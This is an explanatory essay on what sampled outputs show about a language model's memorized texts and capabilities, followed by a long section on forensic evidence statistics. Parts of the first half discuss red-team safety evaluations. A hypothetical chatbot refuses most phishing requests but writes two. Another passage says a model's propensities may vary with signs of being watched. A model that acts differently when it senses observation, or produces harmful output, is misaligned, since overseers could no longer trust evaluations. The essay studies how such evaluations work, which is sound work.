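# What sampled outputs can prove about what an AI model contains or can do

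## What does it mean to say that a model contains a text or can do a task?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge collection of documents, adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, until it is good at predicting what comes next in those documents. Nobody can look at the weights and list the books they contain or the skills the model has learned, so people mostly find out by prompting the model and looking at its outputs.

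Conclusions about a model drawn from samples of its outputs now matter in both copyright lawsuits and safety evaluations. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright, and a growing share of these suits cite the models' outputs. AI companies publish safety evaluations before they release a model, in which they often infer from a few hundred outputs that the model cannot or will not do something dangerous.

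### From a prompt to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Lemley and Cooper use the prompt "The dog barked at the", after which a model might rate "cat" likelier than "chair" or "moon". Suppose, with invented numbers, that only four tokens are in the running:

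| Next token | From the weights | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.625 | 1 |
| postman | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.375 | 0 |
| moon | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| chair | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

For a longer continuation, multiply. Say that after "cat" the model gives a full stop 0.6, "and" 0.3 and "next" 0.1, and that after "cat next" it gives "door" 0.8. The continuation "cat next door" then has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, write this generation probability, for a continuation *y* of ℓ tokens after a prompt *p*, as

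$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Such products shrink fast. Fifty tokens at 0.5 apiece come to about 10⁻¹⁵, fifty at 0.9 to about 0.005, and fifty at 0.99 to about 0.6. If a model regularly produces a given fifty-token passage word for word, it must be close to certain at nearly every step.

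The weights fix only the first column of numbers in the table. The rest depend on the decoding rule, the procedure for picking a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw (the software raises each to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to sum to one), so that a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most likely tokens. These choices can decide whether a text ever appears. With the same weights and prompt, plain sampling produces "cat next door" 4% of the time, but greedy decoding never does, because it ends the sentence after "cat". Top-k sampling with *k* = 2 never produces it either, because "next" is only the third most likely token at its step.

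A single sampled output is therefore one draw from a distribution, and we learn about as much from it as from one roll of a die that may be loaded. Someone who runs the prompt 25 times with plain sampling still has a 36% chance of never seeing "cat next door", and would need 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating a greedy run adds almost no information, because the output stays the same apart from small effects of hardware and numerical precision. Researchers who have the weights can skip sampling, feed in the passage and read off the probability of each token, but users of a commercial chatbot usually see only the sampled outputs.

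### Four claims about a text

People who say that a novel is "in" a model may mean one of several things. Some mean that the novel was in the training data, which is called membership. Cooper and colleagues count near-copies as the same text here, since stray punctuation does not change which text the model was trained on. Others mean that the weights encode the text, so that the model gives it unusually high probability, which is called memorization. Others mean that somebody has found a prompt that makes the model output the text, exactly or nearly so, which is called extraction. And some mean that ordinary users will come across the text in the model's outputs.

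If a text can be extracted from a model, the model has memorized it, and if the model has memorized it, the text was in the training data. But a text can be in the training data without being memorized, and can be memorized without being extractable. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes extraction as a kind of indirect measurement. Prompting may be the only way to detect memorized text at present, but the text is in the weights whether or not anyone has prompted for it.

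A model trained on a novel may reproduce nearly all of it or only imitate it. Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta lets anyone download, generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. The match was 99.2%, and most of the differences were formatting and American spelling. They tried a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data, and got pages of fluent imitation but no passage close to the original. The output did name the narrator, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. That detail could have come from the novel or from a review of it, so it is weak evidence that the weights hold Kadrey's prose.

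Even if a model's weights encode a passage, ordinary users may not see it, because a commercial product's filters can block it. Lemley and Cooper use "extraction" only for deliberate attempts and call unintended reproduction "regurgitation". They say researchers poorly understand how often regurgitation happens. A plaintiff who gets a chapter out of a model with a carefully chosen prompt may have proved memorization, but that doesn't show how many customers have read the chapter.

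### Four claims about a skill

A claim that a model has a skill can likewise mean several things: that it solved a problem once, that it solves such problems reliably, that it could solve them with better elicitation (better prompts, tools, more attempts or some further training), or that it tends to solve them when left to itself. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes the last two by calling what a system can do its capabilities and what it tends to do its propensities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, predicted success on tasks better when they used measures of both. They point out that a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion.

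Claims about skills also come in degrees. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present, or robustly present. One genuine success shows that the capability is not completely absent, but it doesn't show whether the model would still succeed if the task were worded differently.

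A failure may be misleading too. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of testing whether a base model, which hasn't been trained to act as a chatbot, can track another person's mistaken belief. If the model can't answer in the required format, a grader who reads only the output will mark it wrong, even if it assigns the higher probability to the correct completion.

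### What it is to have a capability

Philosophers have long disputed what "can" means, and Harding and Sharadin apply the dispute to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. One correct answer doesn't show that a model has an ability, since a program that picks tokens at random will sometimes produce a correct sum. So they require reliable success across many problems. They also allow the tester to look for favourable conditions, because a better prompt can turn failure into success without changing the weights. The result is the view they attribute to most practitioners, that a model can do a thing if it reliably does it under some conditions.

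They find even this too generous. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but that is no evidence that it can add. A model that has memorized a benchmark's answer key succeeds in much the same way, though its results look more impressive.

Their own account adds a condition that a model has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks are there because they don't claim that the model has a will. An output counts as an attempt at addition if addition explains it better than the alternatives do. To test this, they check that the output changes when something relevant to addition changes, such as 23 becoming 24, but not when something irrelevant does, such as "+" becoming "plus". The tester discards outputs that fail this test, along with refusals, and counts successes among the rest, so a wrong answer that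 passes the test counts against the capability.

The account has a weakness, which its authors acknowledge. If safety training were so effective that no prompt could draw out an attempt at hate speech, we would want to say that the model had lost the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it "tried". They suggest also requiring that some action leading to success be available to the model, and for a text-only model they understand availability in terms of the probability it gives to the relevant outputs. That seems sensible, but it makes the difference between "cannot" and "almost never does" a matter of degree.

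Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, offer a rival view of the evidence. They treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which one measures by finding the force at which the glass breaks. Measuring arithmetic ability would similarly mean increasing the number of digits step by step and plotting how the chance of a correct answer falls. They define capability as how behaviour varies with the demands of a task, and propensity as how it varies with incentives, such as a user's apparent motives or signs of being watched. On this view, an average benchmark score measures neither. They compare it to dipping eight different objects into a cup of tea, seeing five react, and concluding that the tea's temperature is 62.5%. Likewise, a harmful output that testers provoked with a contrived prompt is a single point from a tiny, hand-picked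 region of the possible inputs.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 98 of 100 requests for a phishing email and writes two convincing ones. Harding and Sharadin would set the refusals aside and count two successes in two attempts. This is some evidence of the capability, but they warn against relying on a handful of attempts. Voudouris and colleagues would attribute the refusals to the model's propensity and ask how the quality of the emails holds up as the intended victims become warier. This test is stricter and hard to meet at present because, as they concede, nobody yet knows which features of a problem make it difficult for a language model. The two emails are enough to support the modest claim that the model can write one convincing phishing email, provided it did not copy them.

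### Luck, misses and error rates

Any judgment about what a model contains or can do has to allow for slips and lucky guesses. Jo and Wilson's position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes a family of statistical models from educational testing that include the probability of each. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A test-taker with both skills answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip. A test-taker who lacks at least one of these skills still answers correctly with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess.

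In statistics, the null hypothesis is the default explanation that a test is meant to reject, for instance that the test-taker lacks the skill or that the text was not in the training data. The false-positive rate is how often the test is positive when there is nothing to find (here *g*), and the true-positive rate is how often it is positive when there is something to find (1 − *s*).

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. They prompted the model with 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 exactly. If a match is used as a test of membership, with the null hypothesis that the passage was not in the training data, the true-positive rate was 7.54% and the false-positive rate was 1.84%. A good model can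 occasionally guess 10 tokens correctly, so Cooper and colleagues insist on a matched comparison with text from outside the training data.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For a passage that matches in this test, it is about 0.018. People often misread this as the probability that the passage was absent from training. The same test, run on 10,000 passages of which only 100 were training text, would flag about 8 of those 100 and about 182 of the other 9,900, so about 96% of its flags would be wrong. Forensic scientists handle this problem with likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is under each of two hypotheses.

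The test found no match for 92% of the training passages and 98% of the later ones. Cooper and colleagues treat such a failure as no evidence that a text was absent from training. By these figures it is evidence, but very weak, because the test nearly always fails whether or not a passage was in training. Requiring a match of 50 tokens lowers the false-positive rate to 0.04%, and the single passage behind that figure turned out to be training text, so a match is now strong evidence that a text was in training. But the test also misses more than 99% of the training passages, which makes a failure even weaker evidence of absence.

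One good success can thus establish that something is present, but failures are evidence of absence only to the extent that the test could have detected it. The same holds for skills. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a reproduced success is strong evidence of a capability when the procedure rarely yields false positives, and that a clean run, one with no harmful outputs, is sometimes stronger evidence than a single harmful output. Suppose a model is tested on AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, and the prompts are treated as independent trials. A behaviour that occurs on 1% of prompts would appear at least once in 99.5% of runs, so a clean run is informative. Kaur calculates that it provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output for distinguishing a 1% rate of harm from a 0.5% rate. But if the behaviour occurs once in 100,000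 prompts, 99.5% of runs will be clean even though the model still has the behaviour.

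## How do forensic scientists weigh a match?

Forensic scientists often compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a bloodstain, a fingerprint or a fired bullet, with a sample from a known source. When the two match, the strength of the evidence depends on how many other sources would also have matched. If the burglar and the suspect both wear size 9 shoes, many other people do too, whereas a shared DNA profile may leave only a handful of possible people in the country. The arithmetic is simple, and the disputes are mostly about who should do it and where the numbers come from.

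### Bayes' rule and the division of labour

Take two rival hypotheses: the prosecution's, that the suspect is the source of the trace (*H*ₚ), and the defence's, that somebody else is (*H*d). Bayes' rule gives the odds between them once some evidence *E* has come in:

$$\frac{P(H_p \mid E)}{P(H_d \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_p)}{P(E \mid H_d)} \times \frac{P(H_p)}{P(H_d)}$$

The vertical bar means "given". The last fraction is the prior odds, how probable the prosecution's hypothesis was relative to the defence's before the evidence. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the suspect is the source divided by its probability if somebody else is. Their product is the posterior odds.

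Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003) give an example in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*. Someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the suspect left the specimen, which is odds of one to four. The laboratory is certain to report a match if he did and has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting one if he didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 250 to one, which raises the probability from 20% to 99.6%. A ratio of one would have left the odds unchanged, and a ratio below one would have lowered them.

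The statistician Dennis Lindley laid the groundwork for using this rule in forensic science in 1977. In *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, Cuellar (2025) explains that many forensic statisticians now recommend that the expert report the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supply the prior odds. The prior odds depend on motives, alibis and eyewitnesses, which a laboratory scientist is no better at judging than anyone else. An expert who states the probability that the suspect left the trace has to make an assumption about the prior odds, and so takes over part of the jury's job.

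Jurors often find likelihood ratios hard to understand. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes therefore publishes a scale of verbal equivalents, on which a ratio of 50 is "moderate" support, 500 is "moderately strong" and 5,000 is "strong". The words are easier to understand, but calculating the updated odds requires the numerical ratio, which is multiplied by the prior odds.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

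Suppose a man steals a purse in a city of two million people, and a witness says he had red hair and brown eyes. Records show that 200 people in the city fit that description. The police find one of them living near the scene, and the prosecutor tells the jury that only one person in 10,000 fits the description, so the chance that the defendant is innocent is one in 10,000.

This is the prosecutor's fallacy. The prosecutor has taken the probability that an innocent person would fit the description for the probability that a person who fits it is innocent. If the jury knew nothing else, the defendant would be one of 200 equally likely people, and the chance that he is innocent would be 99.5%. In odds, the likelihood ratio is about 10,000, but the prior odds are about one to two million, so the posterior odds are only about one to 200. (The city is Cuellar's example, though the arithmetic here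 goes a little further.)

The problem remains even with rarer features. In an example that Plus Magazine reported, the statistician Philip Dawid imagines a DNA profile that one person in 10 million has, in a population of 40 million. About four people will have the profile, and three of them are innocent. Based on the DNA alone, the chance that the defendant is not the source is about three in four.

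Reporting a likelihood ratio doesn't prevent the fallacy. Cuellar shows that anyone who hears "the ratio is 100" and concludes "so the odds of guilt are 100 to one" has assumed prior odds of one to one. In her example, a disguised real case, a murdered man's jacket was missing the pull tab from a zipper, and a year later the police found a matching tab in the defendant's backyard. The shop's buyer said he had ordered five million such zippers for the state. To get a likelihood ratio, Cuellar also needed the number of pull tabs of other kinds, which she guessed was 500 million. That makes the ratio 101, the prior odds one to 505 million, and the posterior odds about one to five million.

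The guess has no effect on the final odds, because with ten times as many zippers of other kinds, the ratio would be roughly ten times larger and the prior odds roughly ten times smaller. But a jury that hears only the ratio would be much more impressed by the larger one. The prior odds are also open to question, since they treat the tab in the defendant's yard as no more likely to be the victim's than any other tab in the state. A jury with other reasons to suspect the defendant would start with higher prior odds.

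The best-known real case is that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose two babies died suddenly in the late 1990s. An expert witness at her trial put the chance of one such natural death at about one in 8,500 and squared it to get one in 73 million for two. Squaring is valid only if the deaths were independent, which they may not have been, because siblings share genes and a home. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that she was innocent. The jury needed to compare the probabilities of two very rare events, a double natural death and a double murder.

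### A match found by searching a database

Police now often have no suspect until a computer compares DNA from the scene with every profile in a database. Statisticians have disagreed about whether a match found this way, called a "cold hit", is weaker evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected.

In a hypothetical case, 10 million people could have left a stain, and one person in a million has its profile. A search of a database holding 100,000 of those people finds exactly one match. In reports of 1992 and 1996, the US National Research Council argued that such a match is weaker evidence than one found without a search, because searching so many people makes a chance match more likely. Here the chance of at least one coincidental match is nearly 10% even if the culprit isn't in the database. The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly replied that the match is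 slightly stronger evidence against the matching man than it would have been without a search, because the search also cleared the other 99,999 people.

Anders Stockmarr then used likelihood ratios, as Balding and Donnelly had, and reached the opposite conclusion. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy and the two-stain problem*, a 2003 article, resolves the conflict using posterior odds. In the imaginary case, Balding and Donnelly's hypothesis is that this man is the source, which has a likelihood ratio of about a million and prior odds of about one to 10 million. Stockmarr's hypothesis is that somebody in the database is the source, which has a likelihood ratio of only 10 but prior odds of one to 99. Both calculations give posterior odds of about one to 10, which makes sense because about 10 of the 9.9 million people outside the database will also have the profile.

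So the search doesn't weaken the match as evidence. But with a cold hit, there may be no other evidence against the suspect, and then the prior odds are so low that the case depends almost entirely on the match. Balding and Donnelly also set aside the possibility of laboratory error, which they acknowledged would matter in practice.

### The laboratory's own mistakes

In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child, although eleven witnesses had placed him in another state. A DNA test had apparently matched him to the semen, but the laboratory had failed to separate the girl's DNA from the rapist's, and the mixture happened to look like Durham's profile. He was serving a 3,000-year sentence when further tests cleared him, and the state released him in 1997. Two other laboratories, one in Philadelphia and one belonging to Cellmark Diagnostics, reported false matches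 in rape cases after accidentally switching samples.

Thompson and colleagues worked out what such mistakes do to the likelihood ratio. Let *m* be the chance that an innocent person's profile matches by coincidence, and *f* the chance that the laboratory reports a match when the profiles differ. If the suspect is the source, the profiles do match, and they assume for simplicity that the laboratory always reports it. The probability of a reported match is then 1. If he is not the source, a reported match can come about in two ways:

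- The profiles match by coincidence, with probability *m*, and the laboratory reports this correctly.
- The profiles differ, with probability 1 − *m*, and the laboratory reports a match anyway, with probability *f*.

Adding the two gives the denominator of the likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{1}{m + f(1-m)}$$

If *m* is one in a billion and *f* is one in 1,000, the denominator is almost exactly 0.001, so the ratio is about 1,000, not a billion. However rare the profile is, the ratio can never exceed 1/*f*. Once coincidence is much less likely than error, further work on the rarity of DNA profiles adds almost nothing.

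With prior odds of one to 1,000, roughly a cold hit with no other evidence, this match brings the odds only to one to one. Thompson and colleagues calculated the posterior odds for a range of other values:

| Coincidental match, *m* | *f* = 0 | *f* = 1 in 10,000 | *f* = 1 in 1,000 | *f* = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
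| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

They use two old maxims to judge whether such odds would justify a conviction. William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which suggests a threshold of 10 to one. Thomas Starkie put the number of guilty people at 99. In the table, a match reaches Starkie's threshold only if the laboratory never makes errors. But if other evidence had already made the suspect's guilt twice as likely as his innocence, even the worst combination in the table would give odds of 182 to one, which exceeds both thresholds.

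With prior odds of one to 1,000 and a false-positive rate *f* of 1%, only about one in 11 of the matches a laboratory reports is real. People easily assume that the laboratory must be right about 99% of them, an error that Thompson and colleagues call the false positive fallacy. It has the same form as the prosecutor's fallacy.

Nobody has a good figure for *f*. Commentators around 2003 put it between one in 100 and one in 1,000, but proficiency tests at the time were small, possibly easier than real casework, and usually announced in advance. The rate also depends on the case. Switched samples are less likely in a database search, for instance, because the laboratory analyses the two samples at different times and often in different places. Testing twice helps if the errors are independent, since two tests that each go wrong once in 100 would both go wrong once in 10,000. But a second analyst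 might well have misread the mixture in Durham's case the same way. Yet many courts refused to hear about a DNA match without a valid estimate of *m*, while none had rejected a match for lack of an estimate of *f*.

### How often are examiners wrong?

The false-positive rate matters even more for fingerprints and bullets. In the traditional method, an examiner compares two patterns by eye and decides whether they have the same source, usually without an estimate of how often a coincidental resemblance occurs. A jury therefore needs to know how often examiners wrongly report a match to judge how much weight an identification deserves.

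Some early DNA experts testified that false positives were impossible, which they could defend only by leaving out human error. Fingerprint examiners had made similar claims for much longer. In 2009 the National Research Council strongly criticized the scientific basis of several forensic methods. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers advising President Obama, later reviewed more than 2,000 papers. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), PCAST asked for evidence from black-box studies. In these studies, researchers give examiners pairs of items whose true sources the researchers know, and record the answers without asking how the examiners reached them.

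By then, the most influential black-box study of fingerprints was five years old. The FBI and the research organisation Noblis had given 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. Five examiners made a total of six false identifications, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Wrongly excluding a true match was far more common. The false-negative rate was 7.5%, and 85% of examiners made at least one such error. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, concludes from this that fingerprint examination is highly reliable and tilted towards avoiding false incriminations.

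PCAST accepted that fingerprint comparison was valid, but the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* quotes its warning that the false-positive rate could be as high as one in 306 according to the FBI study, and one in 18 according to a study by another crime laboratory. These are upper confidence bounds, not best estimates. In the FBI study, examiners gave a definite answer on 3,628 pairs of usable prints from different fingers and got six wrong, or about one in 600. If the true rate were one in 306, a study of that size would produce six errors or fewer only 5% of the time. PCAST reported the bound so that a defendant wouldn't suffer if a small study had missed errors by luck.

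The higher figure came from a Miami-Dade police study, which recorded 42 false identifications in 995 definite answers. As many as 35 of the 42 may have been clerical errors, and without them the bound is one in 73. Someone interested in examiners' skill would leave those errors out, but a clerical error that puts a defendant at the scene harms him as much as a misread print would.

PCAST was more critical of firearms analysis. It found only one properly designed study of whether examiners can tell which gun fired a cartridge case, and concluded that the method had not yet been shown to be valid. The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) complained that the report portrayed commonly used methods unfavourably. In an addendum, PCAST said it had invited critics to send studies it had missed. Twenty-six parties replied, and the Justice Department concluded that it had no studies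 to add.

The FBI and the Ames Laboratory recruited 173 firearms examiners to test their accuracy. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (2021) gives their false-positive rates as 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, and their false-negative rates as 2.87% and 1.87%. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,156 comparisons by 49 examiners, including some of damaged bullets, which earlier studies had left out.

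The newest large study of fingerprints is *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025). It tested the worry, much like the one about cold hits in DNA, that a computer searching the FBI's enormous collection for the prints most similar to one from a crime scene may find a stranger's print that looks very like it. Each of the 156 examiners received 100 pairs of prints, 20 from the same finger and 80 from different people. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, add that the examiners didn't know these proportions and could not skip a pair. Of the responses to pairs from different people, 0.2% were false identifications, and the 2025 study found no evidence that the larger collection had raised the rate.

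One examiner made most of those false identifications. Similarly, in the FBI and Ames firearms study, 13 of the 173 examiners made almost half of the errors. An average rate therefore overstates how often most examiners err and greatly understates it for a few, and a jury seldom knows which kind is testifying. Clustered errors also make the confidence bounds less reliable, because the usual formulas treat every response as independent. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies in forensic science* (2019) questions that assumption. If recruiting one error-prone examiner can double a study's error rate, the real uncertainty is larger than the formulas suggest.

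*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) argues that examiners who volunteer for such studies may be better than examiners in general, and that ignoring missing answers may make the error rates too low. In the 2025 fingerprint study, about 9% of the assigned comparisons received no response.

Examiners have replies to much of this, some of them good. Those in the FBI and Ames study complained that they could not fire the gun again to make more specimens or find out how much time had passed between firings, as they might in a real laboratory. Black-box studies also usually test examiners working alone, whereas many laboratories have a second examiner check identifications. In the 2011 fingerprint study, having another participant examine the prints independently would have caught every false identification. In the 2025 study, no two examiners made the same false identification,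 though 15% of the wrong exclusions recurred.

These replies suggest that a careful laboratory does better than the studies imply. But a second examiner who knows that the first found a match may not judge independently, and examiners who know they are being tested may take more care than usual. Biedermann raises a more basic doubt in *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?* (2026): a blood test performs in a clinic much as it did in its validation study because the kit and the samples are much the same, whereas crime-scene traces vary greatly in quality and examiners differ from one another. He still thinks the rates are worth having as a rough starting point that courts can adjust to the case.

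Official guidance no longer supports claims of infallibility. Under a 2023 official note to the US federal rule on expert evidence, forensic experts should avoid claims of "absolute or one hundred percent certainty" when their method is subjective. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for US judges, quotes this note.

### What to do with "inconclusive"

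Examiners can usually answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". (They can also decline to compare a print at all because it has "no value".) The error rate depends heavily on what one does with the inconclusive answers. Setting aside the "no value" responses, the percentages from the 2025 fingerprint study give these rates:

| Inconclusive answers count as | Error rate, different people | Error rate, same finger |
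|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.24% | 5.0% |
| Nothing (left out) | 0.29% | 6.3% |
| Wrong | 15.8% | 25.7% |

The choice mattered even more in the Ames Laboratory's 2014 firearms study, on which PCAST relied. Examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, with 22 false identifications and 735 inconclusive answers. The error rate is 1.0% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 1.5% if they are left out, as PCAST did, and 35% if they count as errors. Most researchers count them as correct, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, although a major provider of proficiency tests counted them as errors until about 1998. High error rates in ballistics seem to have been part of the reason for the change.

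Examiners argue that "inconclusive" is the right answer when a print is smudged or a bullet is crushed, and that marking it wrong would reward guessing. Critics answer that if it always counts as correct, an examiner can get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time. Both objections are valid. An inconclusive answer is good judgment when a print is hopelessly smudged but a failure of some kind when both prints are clear, so a rule that scores all inconclusive answers the same way will score one of these cases wrongly.

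Two recent proposals try to separate these cases. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, assess whether an analyst followed the method separately from how well the method distinguishes same-source pairs from different-source pairs. An inconclusive answer can then follow the method and still be a sign that the method distinguishes them poorly. Luby and Kadane (2025) look at the pattern of answers. A pair that nearly everyone finds inconclusive is probably too hard, and an examiner who finds everything inconclusive is probably too timid. From this they calculate how much of the inconclusive total to attribute to the examiners, and call the result a "failure rate".

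Biedermann welcomes the analysis but not the new rate. He argues that an error is a mismatch between what the examiner says and the truth, and that an examiner who says "inconclusive" has made no claim about the source that could be false. Calling that answer wrong requires a value judgment that the examiner should have given a definite answer. He would rather drop the three categories and have examiners report how strongly the features they observed favour one source over another.

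For a juror who has to decide what an examiner's answer means, likelihood ratios are simpler because they don't require calling the answer right or wrong. They compare how often examiners give that answer for same-finger pairs and for pairs from different people. In the 2025 study, examiners answered "identification" for 62.6% of same-finger pairs and 0.2% of pairs from different people, a ratio of roughly 300. For "exclusion" the rates were 4.2% and 69.8%, a ratio of about 1 to 17. For "inconclusive" they were 17.5% and 12.9%, a ratio of about 1.4, which is very weak evidence that the prints came from the same finger.

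With firearms, an inconclusive answer may even favour the defence. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, a re-examination of several black-box studies, found that in some regions examiners gave notably more inconclusive answers for bullets and cartridge cases from different guns than for those from the same gun. A jury there that treats an inconclusive answer as neutral is therefore ignoring mild evidence for the defence.

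Biedermann points out a serious limit of ratios calculated this way. They measure how strong an examiner's conclusion is as evidence on average, so "identification" gets the same ratio of 300 whether the print was sharp with twenty or more distinguishing features or smeared with fewer than ten. A ratio based on the print itself would differ between the two, but someone would have to calculate it for each print.

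### Whose likelihood ratio?

Courts have not always accepted such calculations. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales quashed a murder conviction that rested partly on shoe marks. The examiner had given the sole pattern a ratio of 5, the size 10, the wear 2 and the damage 1, and multiplied them to get 100. He then told the jury that the marks gave "moderate" support to the claim that the defendant's trainers had made them, without disclosing the calculation. The court objected to this, and found the data on how many people wore such shoes too uncertain for a calculation of this kind. It limited such formulas to DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base.

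Many forensic scientists and statisticians protested. They argued that an examiner who says a shoe "could have made" a mark must still have some idea of how many other shoes could have made it, and that leaving out the numbers only hides that judgment. A likelihood ratio is a way of reasoning about uncertain evidence, and they thought examiners could use it without a perfect database. They were right about the logic, but the court's complaint about secrecy was also fair, because the defence could have challenged each of the four numbers if the jury had seen them.

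The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes endorsed likelihood ratios in a 2015 guideline, and Britain's Royal Statistical Society has also endorsed them. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use Bayesian theory to object to the practice. They argue that Bayes' rule is for updating one person's beliefs using that person's own prior odds and likelihood ratio, so it doesn't justify a juror combining personal prior odds with an expert's ratio.

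This matters because people who look at the same evidence may get different ratios. The denominator is the probability of the evidence if someone else is the source, which depends on who that person might be. A juror who suspects the defendant's brother should use a much larger chance of a coincidental DNA match than one who suspects a stranger. The expert doesn't know whom the jurors suspect, so the ratio partly depends on the prior, though it was supposed to be independent of it.

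The likelihood ratio can also depend heavily on which statistical model the expert chooses. Lund and Iyer show this with an example in which the evidence is the refractive index of glass fragments from a broken window and from a suspect. The usual textbook analysis assumes that measurements within a pane follow a bell curve. Lund and Iyer also tried other shapes, keeping only those that a standard statistical test could not rule out on the available data, which came from 2,269 pieces of glass and 49 fragments of a single pane. The likelihood ratio changed substantially from one acceptable model to another.

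The other example uses computer-generated fingerprints, with a program scoring the similarity of each pair. In 100,000 comparisons of different fingers, the highest score was 36, while pairs from the same finger scored up to 227. Suppose a new pair scores 37. No different-finger pair scored that high, but 100,000 comparisons are consistent with any rate from zero to about three in 100,000. As the rate approaches zero, the likelihood ratio grows without limit. Any upper limit the expert reports for the ratio therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly different-finger scores tail off above 36.

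Lund and Iyer would still let experts use likelihood ratios. They ask experts to list increasingly strict sets of assumptions and report the range of ratios each allows, so the court can see how much of the result comes from the data. They expect reasonable models to agree well enough for a good DNA sample from a single person, but don't claim this for other kinds of evidence.

Defenders of the ratio replied that nobody recommends the practice the critics were attacking, in which a juror accepts an expert's ratio without question. Lawyers can and do ask in court how the expert arrived at it. This reply answers the complaint about authority better than the complaint about models. Lawyers can expose an assumption through cross-examination, but the jury won't learn how much the ratio would change under a different assumption unless someone has done the calculation.

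The dispute is still open. Cuellar recommends that jurors use the expert's ratio directly, but acknowledges Lund and Iyer's more recent suggestion that experts should help people form their own. Experts in the Netherlands already customarily report a ratio, and researchers test the software that produces it much as others test examiners. They run the software on pairs whose sources they know and check its calibration. If it is well calibrated, a ratio of 1,000 should appear 1,000 times as often for same-source pairs as for different-source pairs.

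Some models fail this test badly. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, 2026) describes results for glass on a standard measure of error, where a perfect system scores 0 and a system that always reports an uninformative ratio of one scores 1. A common model that assumes bell curves scored about 1 until better preparation of the data brought its error down to 0.15. A system at the Netherlands Forensic Institute that corrects its ratios afterwards, using pairs of known origin, reached 0.021 on comparable glass. Vergeer's own method, which trains the model directly to give good ratios, cut the error of earlier uncorrected models by a factor of 4.5 on average but was still 1.5 times worse than the best corrected system. Such tests can reveal that an expert's model overstates the evidence, though they can't settle whom a juror should suspect.

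## When does repeating a training text show that the model memorized it?

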